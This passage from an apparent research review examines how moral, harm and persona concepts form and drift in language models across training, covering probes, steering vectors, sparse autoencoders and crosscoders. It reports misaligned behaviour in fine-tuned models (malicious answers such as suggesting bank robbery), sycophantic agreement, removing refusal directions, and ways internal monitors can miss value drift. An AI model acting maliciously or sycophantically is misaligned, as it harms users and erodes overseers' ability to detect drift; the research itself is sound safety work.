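A probe with 95% accuracy has little room to show further change. Reblitz-Richardson's solution is to measure *fragility*, by adding random noise to the test activations and increasing it until the probe fails:

$$\sigma^* = \min\{\sigma : \text{accuracy on } (h+\varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

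Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry of the activation $h$. The result, $\sigma^*$, is the critical noise. A low $\sigma^*$ means the probe's distinction is fragile.

Suppose the probe's weight vector has length 1 and every test text lies at the same distance $m$ on the correct side of the probe's boundary. The accuracy with noise is then $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, which falls below 60% once $\sigma$ exceeds about $4m$. The critical noise $\sigma^*$ therefore grows with the gap between moral and neutral texts. But multiplying all the activations by 8 also multiplies $m$ and $\sigma^*$ by 8, even though the activations still contain the same information.

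This happened in OLMo-2 1B, where activation entries are typically about eight times larger in the late layers than in the early ones. In raw units, the late layers tolerated 7 times as much noise as the early ones at step 36,000, and almost 15 times as much at step 10,000. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same typical size and retrained the probes, the ratio was about 2.

The correction also removed most of the change over time. The average raw critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which made the moral signal look increasingly fragile, while the rescaled value rose only from 13.8 to 15.0. Reblitz-Richardson treats this as a problem with comparing different layers, and recommends raw values for comparisons within a layer. That seems too permissive for comparisons between checkpoints, because the raw values fell in early, middle and late layers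 alike, which a fixed difference in scale between layers can't explain. The scale must have changed during training too, so anyone who compares checkpoints should correct for it.

A fine-tuning experiment provides better evidence that fragility can show differences that accuracy does not. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint separately on fables and fairy tales, on stock statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on writings by Darwin. The probe's peak accuracy was 74% after the fables and 75% after each of the other two, but the average critical noise was 7.4 after the fables, 6.9 after Darwin and 5.6 after the stock statements.

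Activation size also accounts for much of this gap, since the model trained on stock statements had smaller activations. A later analysis corrected for size and calculated the critical noise exactly instead of using a coarse series of noise levels. The critical noise was 1.37 for the stock statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the two natural texts. The estimated difference between fables and stock statements was 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91. The order therefore stayed the same, but the interval barely excludes zero, and there was only one training run per corpus.

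It is also unclear whether the moral content contributed to this effect. The stock statements are far more repetitive than the other texts, and Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model memorised their templates. Training on equally repetitive statements about a non-moral topic, such as metals, would show whether repetition alone makes the moral signal fragile.

### Seven kinds of harm in Olmo 3 7B

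The report *harmfulness directions in olmo*, by Maruyama, Pace and Pacchiardi, follows a larger model, Olmo 3 7B, across 39 checkpoints from random initialization to the finished Instruct model. The team computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 15 for each of seven kinds of harm: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. The harmless prompts all came from Alpaca.

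On held-out prompts from the same sources, the AUROC was already very high at initialization, when the parameters are random and the model can't have a concept of harm. Even an untrained network gives each token its own vector, so prompts with different words have different activations, and the direction separates them much as a word count would.

The team then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary. At early checkpoints, the AUROC for some kinds of harm fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but for violence and privacy it stayed near the maximum even at initialization. The AUROC started near chance and rose fairly steadily during pretraining only on the cleaned prompts of Wang and colleagues, which keep the structure of a harmful prompt but remove the harm.

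High scores late in training also need careful interpretation. In another control, the team shuffled the harmful and harmless labels 20 times and computed a direction each time. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but the scores varied much more between shuffles at later checkpoints. A trained model's representations of texts differ strongly along a limited number of directions, so a meaningless direction that happens to align with one of them can separate the two datasets well.

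### When the directions turn

Maruyama, Pace and Pacchiardi measured the cosine similarity between the harm directions at every pair of checkpoints. The checkpoints formed three blocks: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and post-training. Directions were similar within a block and less similar across its boundaries. Uneven spacing between checkpoints doesn't fully explain this pattern, because the boundary between the first two blocks falls among evenly spaced checkpoints. The largest single shift came between the base model and the SFT model. The team did not know how many training steps separated the two, so the result does not show that SFT turns the direction faster than pretraining does.

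The directions for all seven kinds of harm turned at nearly the same times. The team concludes that training was changing the representation space as a whole rather than one concept at a time. The average activation for harmless prompts also moved at those times, which supports this conclusion. But the method makes some synchrony inevitable, because all seven directions start from the average for harmless prompts from the same collection, Alpaca. If the activations for those prompts move, all seven directions change together, even if the representations of harm stay the same. A direction for an unrelated concept would make a good comparison. The team computed one for truthfulness, whose AUROC rose during pretraining instead of starting near the maximum, but did not report how the direction turned.

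Work on Pythia partly fills this gap. Ge and colleagues found that around step 1,000, most features in Pythia-160M turned almost perpendicular to their earlier directions. Afterwards, the features turned more slowly and stayed noticeably similar to their directions just after the change. These features cover all sorts of content, so a harm direction that turns early in pretraining is probably part of a general reorganisation.

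The directions can all turn and still keep the same positions relative to one another. In Olmo 3, violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the general harm direction, and privacy stayed far from it. These relationships settled within the first few thousand steps and then changed little until SFT, when privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer. But some of the pattern was visible at initialization, so shared vocabulary probably accounts for part of it.

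*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports a similar result for the six moral foundations in the 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. The average cosine between their directions was 0.06 at initialization, 0.18 at step 1,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, then declined slowly to 0.29 at step 36,000. Some of the early rise may come from the probes becoming less noisy, because noise lowers the measured cosines. In an earlier run without a fixed random seed for the probes, the average cosine jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38 at some checkpoints. The jumps disappeared when every probe started from the same seed. Anyone who monitors a model by retraining probes at each checkpoint could easily mistake such jumps for drift.

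The alternative is to keep an old direction and apply it to later checkpoints. In Olmo 3, harm directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 separated the prompts throughout pretraining but did worse after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 onward worked well at both stages. This test used the original prompts, and the two collections differ in wording as well as harm. A direction may therefore keep separating them for a longer or shorter time than it keeps detecting harm.

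### Steering with early harm directions

Maruyama, Pace and Pacchiardi also added directions from six checkpoints to the activations of the finished Instruct model, which normally refused 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints often made the output incoherent, and they did not change refusals reliably even after the team scaled them to the size of the model's activations. Directions from about step 100,000 onward changed the refusal rate predictably at low strengths, and those from post-training checkpoints had much larger effects.

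Adding a harm direction could raise the refusal rate to nearly 100%, but subtracting it lowered the rate only modestly. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harm and refusal separately. Perceived harm can trigger a refusal, but the model may also refuse for other reasons, which subtracting the harm direction doesn't remove.

### Persona vectors after 0.2% of pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different date for the same model. It covers persona vectors (concept directions for character traits) for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B.

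Base models do not reliably follow instructions to play a role, so the team gave the model a description of a character called Alex, who wants to cause harm in one version and to help in the other. The model then continued a sentence about, for example, Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. A second language model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the team kept only those that scored above 50 on both. The persona vector is the difference between the two versions' mean activations over the generated text. Like Yu and colleagues, the team set the steering strength as a fraction of the average activation length. They used 0.5 for most traits, compared with a maximum of 0.2 in the questionnaire experiments.

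The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Earlier checkpoints could not write enough coherent text in character, so the traits may have had directions even earlier. At 21 billion tokens, the model was given a sentence about Alex's business competitors to continue. Without steering, it wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them. The judge scored this answer 89.5 for evil and 61.6 for coherence. The humour vector developed much more slowly and still had little effect at the end of pretraining.

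Random directions of the same length had almost no effect, nor did vectors that the team computed after shuffling the continuations' labels. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of these controls. The shuffled vectors are a fairly demanding control because they come from the same texts. But the team did not report whether the evil vector also made the model ruder. The evil and impolite vectors moved in parallel during pretraining, so an early "evil" vector could represent hostility in general.

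The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. They still steered the finished Instruct model toward the same trait, though later vectors generally had larger effects. The content of the trait also changed. The team classified the evil continuations by motive and found that harm done for pleasure became more common early in pretraining.

Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, gave broadly similar results, except that evil vectors from before 13 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the Instruct version. This may be partly because the team used a lower steering strength for evil than for the other traits in this model. Still, the result for evil in Olmo 3 may not hold for other model families.

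Moskvoretskii and colleagues also applied the pretraining vectors to Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training. The effect of the impolite vectors fell at SFT, while the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors fell mainly at DPO. Reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly further. The team describes this as DPO suppressing the traits. More precisely, applying the same evil vector changed the model's answers less after DPO, which is different from the model being less evil without the vector.

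The evil vectors had a larger effect after SFT than before it. The team suggests that vectors are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models. That could explain the larger effect of a new vector extracted from the SFT model, but not of vectors extracted from base checkpoints. For those, SFT may have made the model more responsive to the existing direction.

### Why early persona vectors steer and early harm directions do not

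A training step of Olmo 3 7B uses about twice as many tokens as one of OLMo-2 1B, so the times when moral concepts form are easier to compare in tokens than in steps.

| First result of this kind | Model | Step | Tokens | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe detects moral words | OLMo-2 1B | 1,000 | 2 billion | 0.1% |
| Probe detects moral meaning from combined words | OLMo-2 1B | 5,000 | 11 billion | 0.5% |
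| Persona vectors steer | Olmo 3 7B | 3,000 | 13 billion | 0.2% |
| Harm directions still separate prompts after post-training | Olmo 3 7B | 80,000 | 340 billion | 5% |
| Harm directions steer the finished model | Olmo 3 7B | 100,000 | 420 billion | 7% |

Persona vectors thus seem to become useful about 30 times earlier than harm directions in the same model. Sampling probably explains some of this gap. Maruyama, Pace and Pacchiardi steered with directions from only six checkpoints, so useful harm directions may appear well before step 100,000. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also discarded every checkpoint that could not yet express the trait in coherent text. Extracting a harm direction does not require that ability, so a direction can come from a checkpoint that has learned nothing, and steering with it is bound to fail.

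How the teams built their directions probably matters more. For a persona vector, the model writes about the same situations in both versions, and the average includes only text that shows the intended trait. For a harm direction, the model reads prompts from two collections that differ in vocabulary and style as well as harm. At an early checkpoint, when the model has hardly learned what the prompts mean, these surface differences will make up most of the direction, so there is no reason to expect that adding it to the finished model's activations would cause refusals.

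The outcomes also differ. Every base model can make its text more or less malicious, so an evil vector can work through abilities that pretraining has produced. But a harm direction can increase refusals only if the finished model treats the added signal as harm and refuses because of it. The link from harm to refusal forms largely in post-training, so an early harm direction could in principle represent harm quite well and still fail to increase refusals, if it differs too much from the signal that the link later uses.

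Researchers could easily separate these explanations by building both kinds of direction at the same checkpoints and measuring their effect on the same outcome. For example, they could extract a harm direction from matched text that the model wrote itself and test whether that direction makes continuations more harmful. Until somebody does this, the results don't show that models learn character traits before they learn harm.

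### How a direction can turn and keep its effect

A cosine of 0.3 sounds low, but two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. If $v$ is the final persona vector, scaled to length 1, we can write the early one as

$$u = 0.3\,v + 0.95\,w$$

where $w$ is perpendicular to $v$. The effect of steering depends on how later layers respond to each part. Suppose, as a simplification, that adding a vector changes the trait in proportion to its dot product with some vector $g$. If $g = v$, the early vector has 30% of the final vector's effect. If $g = 0.8v + 0.6w$, the final vector has an effect of 0.8 and the early one an effect of $0.3\times0.8 + 0.95\times0.6 = 0.81$. The two vectors then work equally well, even though the angle between them is more than 70 degrees.

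Moskvoretskii and colleagues found some evidence for the second possibility. At the end of pretraining, they extracted the evil vector in three ways, from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The cosines between the three vectors were all below 0.5, but steering with each raised the average evil score by a similar amount (12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points). The model therefore responds to several rather different directions for evil. But later vectors steer the Instruct model better than early ones, so similarity to the final direction probably helps too. One could split an early vector into the part along the final direction and the remainder, then steer with each separately to see how much it contributes.

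So a persona vector is stable during pretraining in the sense that a strong push along it still produces the trait. A monitor reads activations along a direction instead of adding to them, so it needs its readings to keep tracking the trait. In the example, if training shifts the activations by 1 along $w$, the reading along $u$ rises by 0.95, which is a false alarm if later layers respond only to $v$. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not test whether readings along their early vectors track the trait in later checkpoints. The harm directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 continued to separate harmful from harmless prompts throughout pretraining, but nobody has shown that pushing along them can change what the model does.

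## Does later training change the concepts or how the model uses them?

Instruction tuning changed Gemma-3-4B's moral verdicts far more than it changed what a probe could read from the activations. A probe could distinguish sympathetic from condemning versions of a story both before and after tuning, but the model's verdict depended on the version only after tuning. *Decoded but Unused* traces this framing through the model's layers to find out what changed.

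### From framing to verdict

The stories retell events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. In one, a servant dies holding a door shut so that a girl he has long looked after can escape. The condemning version describes masters who sacrifice a man unable to understand or refuse. The model judges whether the actions were justified. In the instruct model, the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" averaged about −12 for condemning versions (a firm "No") and 0.1 for sympathetic ones (undecided). The median difference between versions was 6.8, well below the mean of 12.18, so some very large shifts raise the average.

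Konrad and colleagues measured the cosine between the framing direction and the vector that favours "Yes" over "No" at every layer. In the base model, it stayed near zero in all 34 layers. In the instruct model, it was below 0.05 up to layer 22 and then rose to 0.31 at layer 25. The important finding is that the instruct model has a clear alignment at that layer, while the base model has almost none. The paper's headline result is that alignment there is 8.4 times larger after tuning, but this multiple is not very informative because the base model's cosine is only 0.037, and two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. If the base model's cosine had been 0.02, the multiple would have been about 15.

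To test whether the instruct model uses the framing, the team copied the final token's activation at layer 20 from a run on one version into a run on the other. They measured the share of the verdict gap that this recovers:

$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{unpatched}}{\text{source} - \text{unpatched}}$$

"Source" is the verdict for the version that supplied the activation, so $R = 1$ means that the patched run gives the source's verdict. Copying from the condemning version recovered 89% of the gap and copying from the sympathetic version recovered 52%, perhaps because the model leans toward condemning anyway. The team also replaced the output of selected attention heads with their average output:

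| Heads replaced in the instruct model | Difference between sympathetic and condemning verdicts |
|---|---|
| None | 12.18 |
| Ten that push most strongly with the framing | 5.04 |
| Ten that push most strongly against it | 14.65 |
| Ten random heads (average of ten draws) | 12.41 |

Ten heads account for 59% of the effect, but this share may be slightly inflated because the team chose and tested the heads on the same dilemmas.

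The cosine captures only part of this pathway. At layer 25, the team took the "Yes"-minus-"No" vector out of a four-dimensional framing subspace, then removed what remained of the subspace. The verdict difference still shrank by 82%, compared with at most 5% for random subspaces. Later layers must therefore convert framing information perpendicular to that vector into a verdict, which a monitor that tracked only the cosine would miss.

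The link also seems fairly specific to moral content. For positive and negative descriptions of things like food and weather, the cosine at layer 25 was only 0.02. The link is more general on the output side, where the moral framing direction also aligned with word pairs such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", but not with "cat" and "dog".

### What one small model can show

Konrad and colleagues conclude that the base model represents the framing but doesn't use it. They ran all of these interventions on the instruct model, so their claim about the base model rests on its unchanged verdict. But the base model may not have been answering the question at all. Its preference for "Yes" barely changed between two very different stories. The confidence interval for its average shift, −0.09 to 0.16, implies that shifts for individual dilemmas had a standard deviation of only about 0.6, compared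 with about 14 in the instruct model. Factual questions about the same stories would test whether the base model was answering. If its answers didn't follow the facts either, its unchanged moral verdict would not be evidence about moral judgement in particular.

The two versions of a story also differ in more than tone. In the door story, the sympathetic version is mostly about what the servant did and the condemning one about what his masters did, so "these actions" refers to different actions. A changed verdict could therefore reflect correct reading rather than susceptibility to framing. The effect persisted in ten dilemmas matched for length and emotional vocabulary (a difference of 10.78) and in 40 with the names removed (6.19, compared with 8.96 with names), but neither control addresses this problem.

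Framing shifted all ten instruct models the team tested, which have 2 to 32 billion parameters, the same way, by 3.6 to 17.8. But the team compared only Gemma-3-4B with its base version, so nobody knows whether instruction tuning produced the effect in the others. In an earlier version of the project, *Shingeki no Features*, steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the verdict gap, so a single direction probably accounts for little of the effect.

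The probe would have missed the change whether the base model was making bad judgments or none at all, so the distinction matters less for monitoring.

### Old features in new situations

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* (2026) that post-training generally reuses existing concepts. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, then used the SAEs to reconstruct the activations of the chat versions. If the chat models relied on many new concepts, the reconstructions should be poor, because the SAEs weren't trained on those concepts.

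The SAEs did only slightly worse. Switching from web text to conversations, still in the base model, raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. So most of the 7 to 8% loss came from the change in text rather than from post-training. SAEs trained directly on chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones.

This could simply mean that post-training hardly changes the activations. The team therefore looked only at tokens for which the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9, which were 13 to 17% of the total. On these tokens, they computed two measures of feature drift, the explained ratio and the intersection ratio:

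$$ER = \frac{\text{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}}, \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\big)}{\text{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}}, x_{\text{base}}\big)}, \qquad IR = \frac{|f_{\text{base}}\cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}}\cup f_{\text{chat}}|}$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and $f$ is the set of features active on a token. An $ER$ below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the old features capture some of what changed. $ER$ ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. $IR$ is the overlap between the features active in the two models, and it ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each token has 100 active features, so the two models share about 18 of them at an $IR$ of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5.

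Both measures need a better baseline. The team selected the tokens on which the models differed most, which makes a low overlap likely. Even a small change in an activation can also alter which 100 features are strongest. An SAE with 65,536 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions can approximate a new direction by combining old ones, so good reconstruction doesn't rule out new concepts.

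The case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B is more convincing. For each of the base and chat models, the team listed the 64 features that responded most to harmful prompts compared with harmless ones. Only 5 features were on both lists. The team then used the features on each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing the approximation built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, much as removing the real direction did. Adding it made the chat model refuse about half of a set of harmless prompts. Removing the approximation built from the base model's list lowered the share of safe answers only to about 70%, and adding it caused almost no refusals.

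All these features come from an SAE trained on the base model, so refusal in the chat model uses at least some directions that existed before post-training. But the better approximation had a cosine of only 0.51 with the real refusal direction, so it accounts for about a quarter of that direction's squared length. The rest could be other old features or something new. The prompts also ended differently, with a chat template in one model and a plain line break in the other, so formatting may explain some of the difference between the lists. Since Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the template track refusal rather than harm, the chat model's list probably shows how refusal formed, not a change in the concept of harm.

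*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) offers similar evidence about attention heads instead of features. It identifies early and late heads that make Llama-3.1-8B agree with a user's opinion. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in the base and instruct models. The instruct model's ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect of the same heads in the base model. Picking the strongest heads in one model exaggerates the difference, but a line fitted to the early heads' effects in the two models still had a slope of 1.33. Training again seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed. Yu and colleagues likewise describe post-training as selectively rewiring moral structure that pretraining created.

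### Features that seem new

An SAE trained on a base model can describe the chat model only in terms of the base model's features. It can find reuse, but it can't find a new feature. A crosscoder, the tool that Ge and colleagues used on Pythia's checkpoints, can in principle find both because it learns from the two models together. If a feature is useless for rebuilding the base model's activations, its base direction $d^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to zero. Researchers summarise this as

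$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

which is 0.5 for a feature equally important in both models and 1 for one found only in the chat model.

Early crosscoders found thousands of apparently new features, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that most of those in Gemma 2 2B were false. The training penalty grew with the length of a feature's direction in each model, so when a concept was weak in the base model, removing the base direction could reduce the penalty by more than it increased the error. The crosscoder could also represent one shared concept as two features, one for each model. To detect these errors, the team measured how much each "chat-only"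 direction helped to rebuild the base model's activations, since a truly new feature should hardly help.

They then trained a crosscoder that drops this penalty and instead keeps only the strongest features in each batch of texts. Most of its chat-only features passed the test. Some responded to harmful instructions, stereotypes, false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. To check the features' importance, they added them to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Over the first nine tokens they measured, adding the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, while adding the less specific half closed 6%.

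These features are specific to the chat model, but the concepts behind them may not be new. About 40% of them are active mainly on the tokens of the chat template, which mark where a message begins and ends. Representing these tokens would have been of little use to the base model. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on different texts, which is the distinction in dispute. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) models changes in the feed-forward blocks instead, but its method has the same limitation. It identifies the texts on which the computation changed, but not whether the underlying representation is new.

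Crosscoders can also miss real changes. When fine-tuning affects only a few situations, a feature for the change does little to improve the overall reconstruction, so the crosscoder uses its limited number of active features for what the two models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the training objective that rewards predicting the difference between the models, and reserves 80% of the features for that difference. Across ten models fine-tuned on narrow data, it found features that changed the trained behaviour when the team steered with them. The method is useful for finding what changed, but because it is designed to isolate differences, its results are poor evidence that post-training mainly creates them.

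An informal study of legal concepts appears to give more direct evidence that later training creates concepts. The experimenter gave several base and instruct models the facts of 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases and tried to predict from their activations how much each decision relied on five principles, such as free expression and due process. This mostly worked in instruct models but not in base models, with Qwen as an exception.

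The result doesn't show that the base models lacked the concepts. Every prompt asked how the court should rule, and the activations came from the prompt's last token, where a base model is less likely to gather the relevant information. Qwen's base models may differ because, according to Galichin and colleagues, they had already trained on a lot of conversation. The 49 cases are also very few for fitting activations with thousands of entries.

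Steering with the legal concepts gave mixed results. In Gemma 2 27B, adding a principle's direction at a tenth of the typical activation length made the principle appear or become more prominent in 11 of 25 opinions, but less prominent in 4. Subtracting the direction removed the principle from 5 opinions but made it more prominent in 7. At five times that strength, the output became gibberish. Copying activations from instruct models into their base versions also generally failed, except with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma and, less clearly, a Qwen model. A direction that predicts a principle well may therefore be a poor way to change how the model uses it.

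The evidence suggests that post-training mainly reuses existing concepts, but this impression comes partly from the methods. SAEs trained on base models can only find reuse, and crosscoders can't reliably confirm that a feature is new. Harm directions rotated sharply during SFT in Olmo 3, but this doesn't show that the concepts changed, since a model can represent an old concept with a new direction.

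### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Reuse could also explain why fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model malicious in unrelated ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice in a single field. These models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields did not become malicious.

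To find out why, the OpenAI team used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts, ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, and steered with the top 1,000. Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest was the "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Several others activate on sarcasm.

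Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. This is good evidence for reuse, because the original model must already have had the feature and a link from it to behaviour. The team's explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character, so activating that character makes the training examples easier to predict, but it also brings out the character's other behaviour.

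Two further results fit this explanation. First, o3-mini, a reasoning model, also became misaligned when reinforcement learning rewarded it for wrong answers, although a reward carries far less information about malice than a written example does. Second, the misalignment caused by training on insecure code was easy to reverse. Training that model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%.

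The toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before the behavioural test detected misalignment. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose only once at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature also separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly, though this is less impressive because the team had ranked the features using many of the same misaligned models. They also knew what misbehaviour to look for. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona was still in the top 100, but a developer would have had to recognise that it was important.

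In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same field, to exclude changes that come only from the topic. Features for jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm rose, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning made at most 35% misaligned in any of the models.

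Monitoring is harder because most of the features that shifted furthest had nothing to do with alignment, and the size of a feature's shift did not predict how strongly it could change behaviour. Only 20% of the features that the team had picked as likely causes produced misalignment when used for steering. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature that fell most was one for the normal assistant persona, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1%. A monitor that tracks only increases in an "evil" signal could therefore miss the loss of the assistant persona that normally suppresses misalignment.

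The most direct test of whether fine-tuning reuses existing features identifies them before any harmful fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Since the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The resulting subspaces were similar across four unrelated domains. When Nadaf removed the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared subspace to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned.

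However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may not have acted specifically on that behaviour's spread to other topics. The subspace came from an instruct model, so the experiment also doesn't show whether it formed in pretraining or post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found evil persona vectors early in Olmo 3's pretraining, which makes an origin in pretraining plausible.

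### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning also changes activations on texts that have nothing to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

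$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\big)$$

Here $i$ is the text and $j$ the position. They then identified words that this difference makes more likely. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, the words included "cat" and "kitty". An AI agent with access to such readings identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models. Without these readings, the best agent identified it in 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts to the models.

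Internal monitoring is harder than this suggests. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace. When the team mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer identify the purpose of the training. The team suspects that the traces are a form of overfitting, because a model trained only on examples about baking can lower its error by always favouring baking slightly. A trace also tends to reveal a topic more readily than a value. From the readings alone, the agent noticed harmful training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six emergently misaligned models.

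Identifying the purpose of fine-tuning may not require access to activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) tries to identify it by comparing the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. An internal monitor should therefore have to outperform both this kind of comparison and a set of test questions.

### What to measure when the use of a concept changes

Gemma and the emergently misaligned models changed in different ways, so they call for different measurements. In GPT-4o, a feature that could already produce malicious answers became more active. Measuring activations along a fixed direction can detect this if someone has identified the right direction. In Gemma, the information about framing was present throughout, but its effect on the answer changed. Measurements along the framing direction, or from a probe retrained at every checkpoint, could remain stable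 despite this change.

To detect the second kind of change, a monitor has to intervene. One simple option is to add the same concept direction $\hat v$ at every checkpoint $k$ and measure how far the verdict moves:

$$G_k = \frac{\text{verdict}_k(h + \alpha\hat v) - \text{verdict}_k(h)}{\alpha}$$

The strength $\alpha$ should be a fixed fraction of the typical activation length, since that length changes in training. A rise in $G_k$ means the model has become more sensitive to the concept, even if the concept's level is unchanged. Patching whole activations between matched prompts would be a useful second test, because the direction itself can rotate and because steering along one framing direction had so little effect in Gemma.

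The cosine between a concept and the verdict vector is easier to compute but less reliable. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a peak cosine of 0.25, not far below Gemma-3-4B's 0.31, but framing moved its verdict less than a third as much. A low $G_k$ can also mislead, because a base model may ignore the question. The monitor should therefore include factual questions in the same format, and compare the run with one trained on harmless data from the same field, as Vetter and colleagues did. If $G_k$ changes only in the suspect run while the factual answers stay accurate, that would be much better evidence of value drift than a shift in activations alone.

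## How is value drift seen in behaviour, and can the training data predict it?

An internal monitor is useful only if its readings correspond to what the model does, so researchers need a separate measure of behaviour to check it against. Two studies that asked the same questions of several checkpoints reached different conclusions about whether preference training changes a model's values, partly because they measured different things.

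### Values as stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured the positions that models take on contested topics. They collected 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. At every checkpoint, the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. For a topic $T$ and a stance $s$, the model's value at checkpoint $k$ is the average of these probabilities over all questions $x$ and answers $y$:

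$$v_k(T)_s = \text{mean}_{x,y}\; p(s\mid x,y,T), \qquad M_s = v_{k'}(T)_s - v_k(T)_s$$

$M_s$ is the *drift magnitude* between checkpoints $k$ and $k'$. The team also measured *drift time*, the fraction of training steps that pass before a stance nears its highest or lowest point.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions. Neither is designed to teach values. With WildChat, the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and most of the change came within the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, that probability rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

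Part of the change from the base model may come from learning to answer questions at all. The difference between the two datasets is better evidence that SFT sets a model's values, because the models trained on each dataset both learned to answer. But the label "neutral" is ambiguous, because GPT-4o had only three labels to choose from and presumably counted refusals as neutral. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's effect to GPT-3.5's habit of refusing or not taking sides.

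### Does preference training change values?

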